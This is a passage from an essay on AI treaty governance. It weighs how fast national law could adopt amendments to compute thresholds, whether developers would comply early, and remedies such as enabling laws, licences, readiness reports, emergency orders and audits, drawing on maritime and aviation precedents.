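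The case for optimism is that very few governments have to act quickly. If only the United States and China matter at first, and each has a 90% chance of being ready, the chance that both are ready is 81%. Scher and colleagues think that if both countries stopped, the next closest competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years, so the other members would have roughly that long to write their laws before their companies became the main concern. Since most amendments would change a number or a list, each country could do the difficult legislative work once, before the first amendment.

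This argument is weaker for low thresholds, because they cover more companies and countries. It also assumes that neither leading country delays to give its own companies an advantage, a motive that was rare in shipping.

Others would keep some of the delay because nobody yet knows how to write a good test. Small changes to the wording of questions can significantly alter a model's results. Britain's AI safety institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a model as safe. A model that answers biology questions well may still be unable to help an amateur make a weapon. METR changed its view of the obstacles to AI progress several times during its 11 weeks at Anthropic, so a rule based on its early view might have looked wrong by the end.

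A few months of expert comment could catch mistakes like these, as it might have for the Wassenaar definition of hacking software. But most of the delay in the shipping record, including Britain's delay on fire safety, involved no scrutiny.

The optimistic view seems right for computing thresholds if the main countries pass enabling laws before the first amendment. If they don't, the pessimistic view is probably right, because even countries that start promptly would take two years to change their laws, and that delay would cancel most of the effect of a tenfold cut in the threshold. Scrutiny justifies a delay of three to six months, or perhaps a year for a complicated new test. Scrutiny matters less when a threshold is lowered, because members can raise it again if it proves too strict.

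### Would developers comply early?

Ships often met IMO's amended rules before their own governments enacted those rules, because other countries could inspect the ships and keep them in port. Some of the conditions that made this early compliance possible also apply to AI developers.

A company that sells access to a model in Europe has to follow EU rules there, even if its data centres are elsewhere. A rule about products sold abroad could therefore influence an American developer before Congress acts. A limit on training is different, because training can take place entirely in one country, like a ferry that never leaves domestic waters.

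Developers also keep some of the most capable models in-house. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the clearest signs of Anthropic's acceleration come from internal models, and that the evidence from public models alone would be open to doubt. A foreign regulator that checks models only when they go on sale would see the internal ones late or never.

AI models are also harder to inspect than ships. A ship surveyor can ask to see a gas meter, but an inspector can't tell from a finished model how many operations went into training it. Inspectors would need access to the data centre or the company's records. Researchers cited by Scholefield and colleagues expect that national institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from their own country.

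Chips give foreign governments more leverage. According to MIRI's draft, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines needed to print them. Losing access to new chips would hurt a developer much more than a fine would. But cutting off a developer would be a major diplomatic step, whereas port inspectors detain ships as part of their normal work.

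Losing a market also matters more to some developers than to others. Europe is worth a great deal to a company that sells subscriptions there, but much less to one that gives its models away or sells mainly in China. Developers may also think that slowing down would let a competitor overtake them, which could hurt them more than losing European customers for a few months.

It is therefore plausible that large companies would comply early with testing rules for models they sell internationally, especially if the tests cost little. There is much less reason to expect early compliance with limits on training or internal use, where a safety treaty may most need it.

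### What the treaty could require

The most useful remedy is to make an enabling law a condition of joining the treaty. *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack, 2024) describes a "strong" form of certification in which a country must put the required trade restrictions into its own law before the organisation certifies it. Harack argues that this reverses the usual problem with sanctions, because governments would have to act together to *avoid* enforcing the rules. A treaty could also require the law to create an offence, set maximum penalties, fund a regulator, and include a power to update the technical limits.

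Requiring each country to finish its legislation before it joins would remove most of the domestic lag on later amendments. It would also make the treaty slower to start and probably reduce its membership. The Council of Europe's AI convention is still short of the ratifications it needs, even though its conditions are far less demanding. A treaty could reduce the problem by applying the requirement only to countries with large data centres.

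Licences could cut the domestic lag further for the companies that matter most. A government would license anyone who trains models on a large scale, and each licence would require the holder to follow the treaty's technical annex, including later amendments. The regulator would send the new figure to licence holders, much as the FAA sends safety directives to airlines, and could suspend a licence without proving a crime. Companies would have to accept duties they had not seen when they applied, so the licence should limit what an amendment can add. In the United States, the regulator would still be wise to adopt each change formally. Licensing does little about a developer that never applies, so the law would also need a separate offence of training without a licence.

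Members could save more time by agreeing on several changes at once. For example, an annex could lower the threshold by two-thirds every year, matching the estimated pace of algorithmic progress, unless members voted otherwise. Each country could put the whole schedule into one law, and developers would know the limits years ahead. If progress sped up or stalled, the schedule would be wrong until members corrected it.

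Readiness reports are the easiest way to stop governments from starting late. Each member would report, perhaps six months before an amendment enters into force, whether its law, regulator and penalties were ready. With a 16-month wait, the report would come at month ten and leave time to fix problems. With a three-month wait, a report made after the vote would come too late to help, so countries would have to report before it. Governments may exaggerate their readiness, and some would report late or not at all, as they do when reporting differences from ICAO standards. Reports could also encourage members to postpone the rule for everyone, as the EU did when its national authorities were not ready. The treaty could prevent this by letting the amendment take effect on time in the countries that are ready.

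For urgent dangers, MIRI's 30-day emergency changes would remove the international wait altogether. They would reach companies only where national law already lets a regulator issue an equally fast order. In a country that needs 24 months to write a new rule, the emergency change would expire about 23 months before the rule was ready. (Members could also agree to apply an ordinary amendment provisionally before it enters into force, but companies would still need a national rule to obey.)

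An expiry date limits the damage from a mistaken order, although a month without a major training run could still be expensive. It also gives developers a reason to wait, because a company that expects the United States or China to veto an extension could pause its work for 30 days and then continue. A limit of 90 days would give the Council more time to examine the evidence and governments a better chance of enforcing the order before it expired. The treaty should also prevent officials from renewing the same order repeatedly without a vote.

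Audits don't speed up national adoption of the amendment they examine, but they could shorten later delays by showing which countries are late and why. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) notes that bodies such as IMO and ICAO sometimes check enforcement as well as the rules themselves, but their audits don't show how long a rule has been missing from national law.

An AI treaty's auditors could measure how long national law takes to catch up by recording four dates for every amendment: when it was adopted, when it entered into force, when the national rule took effect, and when the first inspection under that rule took place. Collecting these dates would take little work if only a few countries had large developers. Some governments would resist publishing the date of the first inspection, because it could reveal what their inspectors could detect, but they could give that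 date to the treaty body in confidence and publish the other three. Auditors would also need to visit each country at least once a year, far more often than the International Maritime Organization's auditors do.
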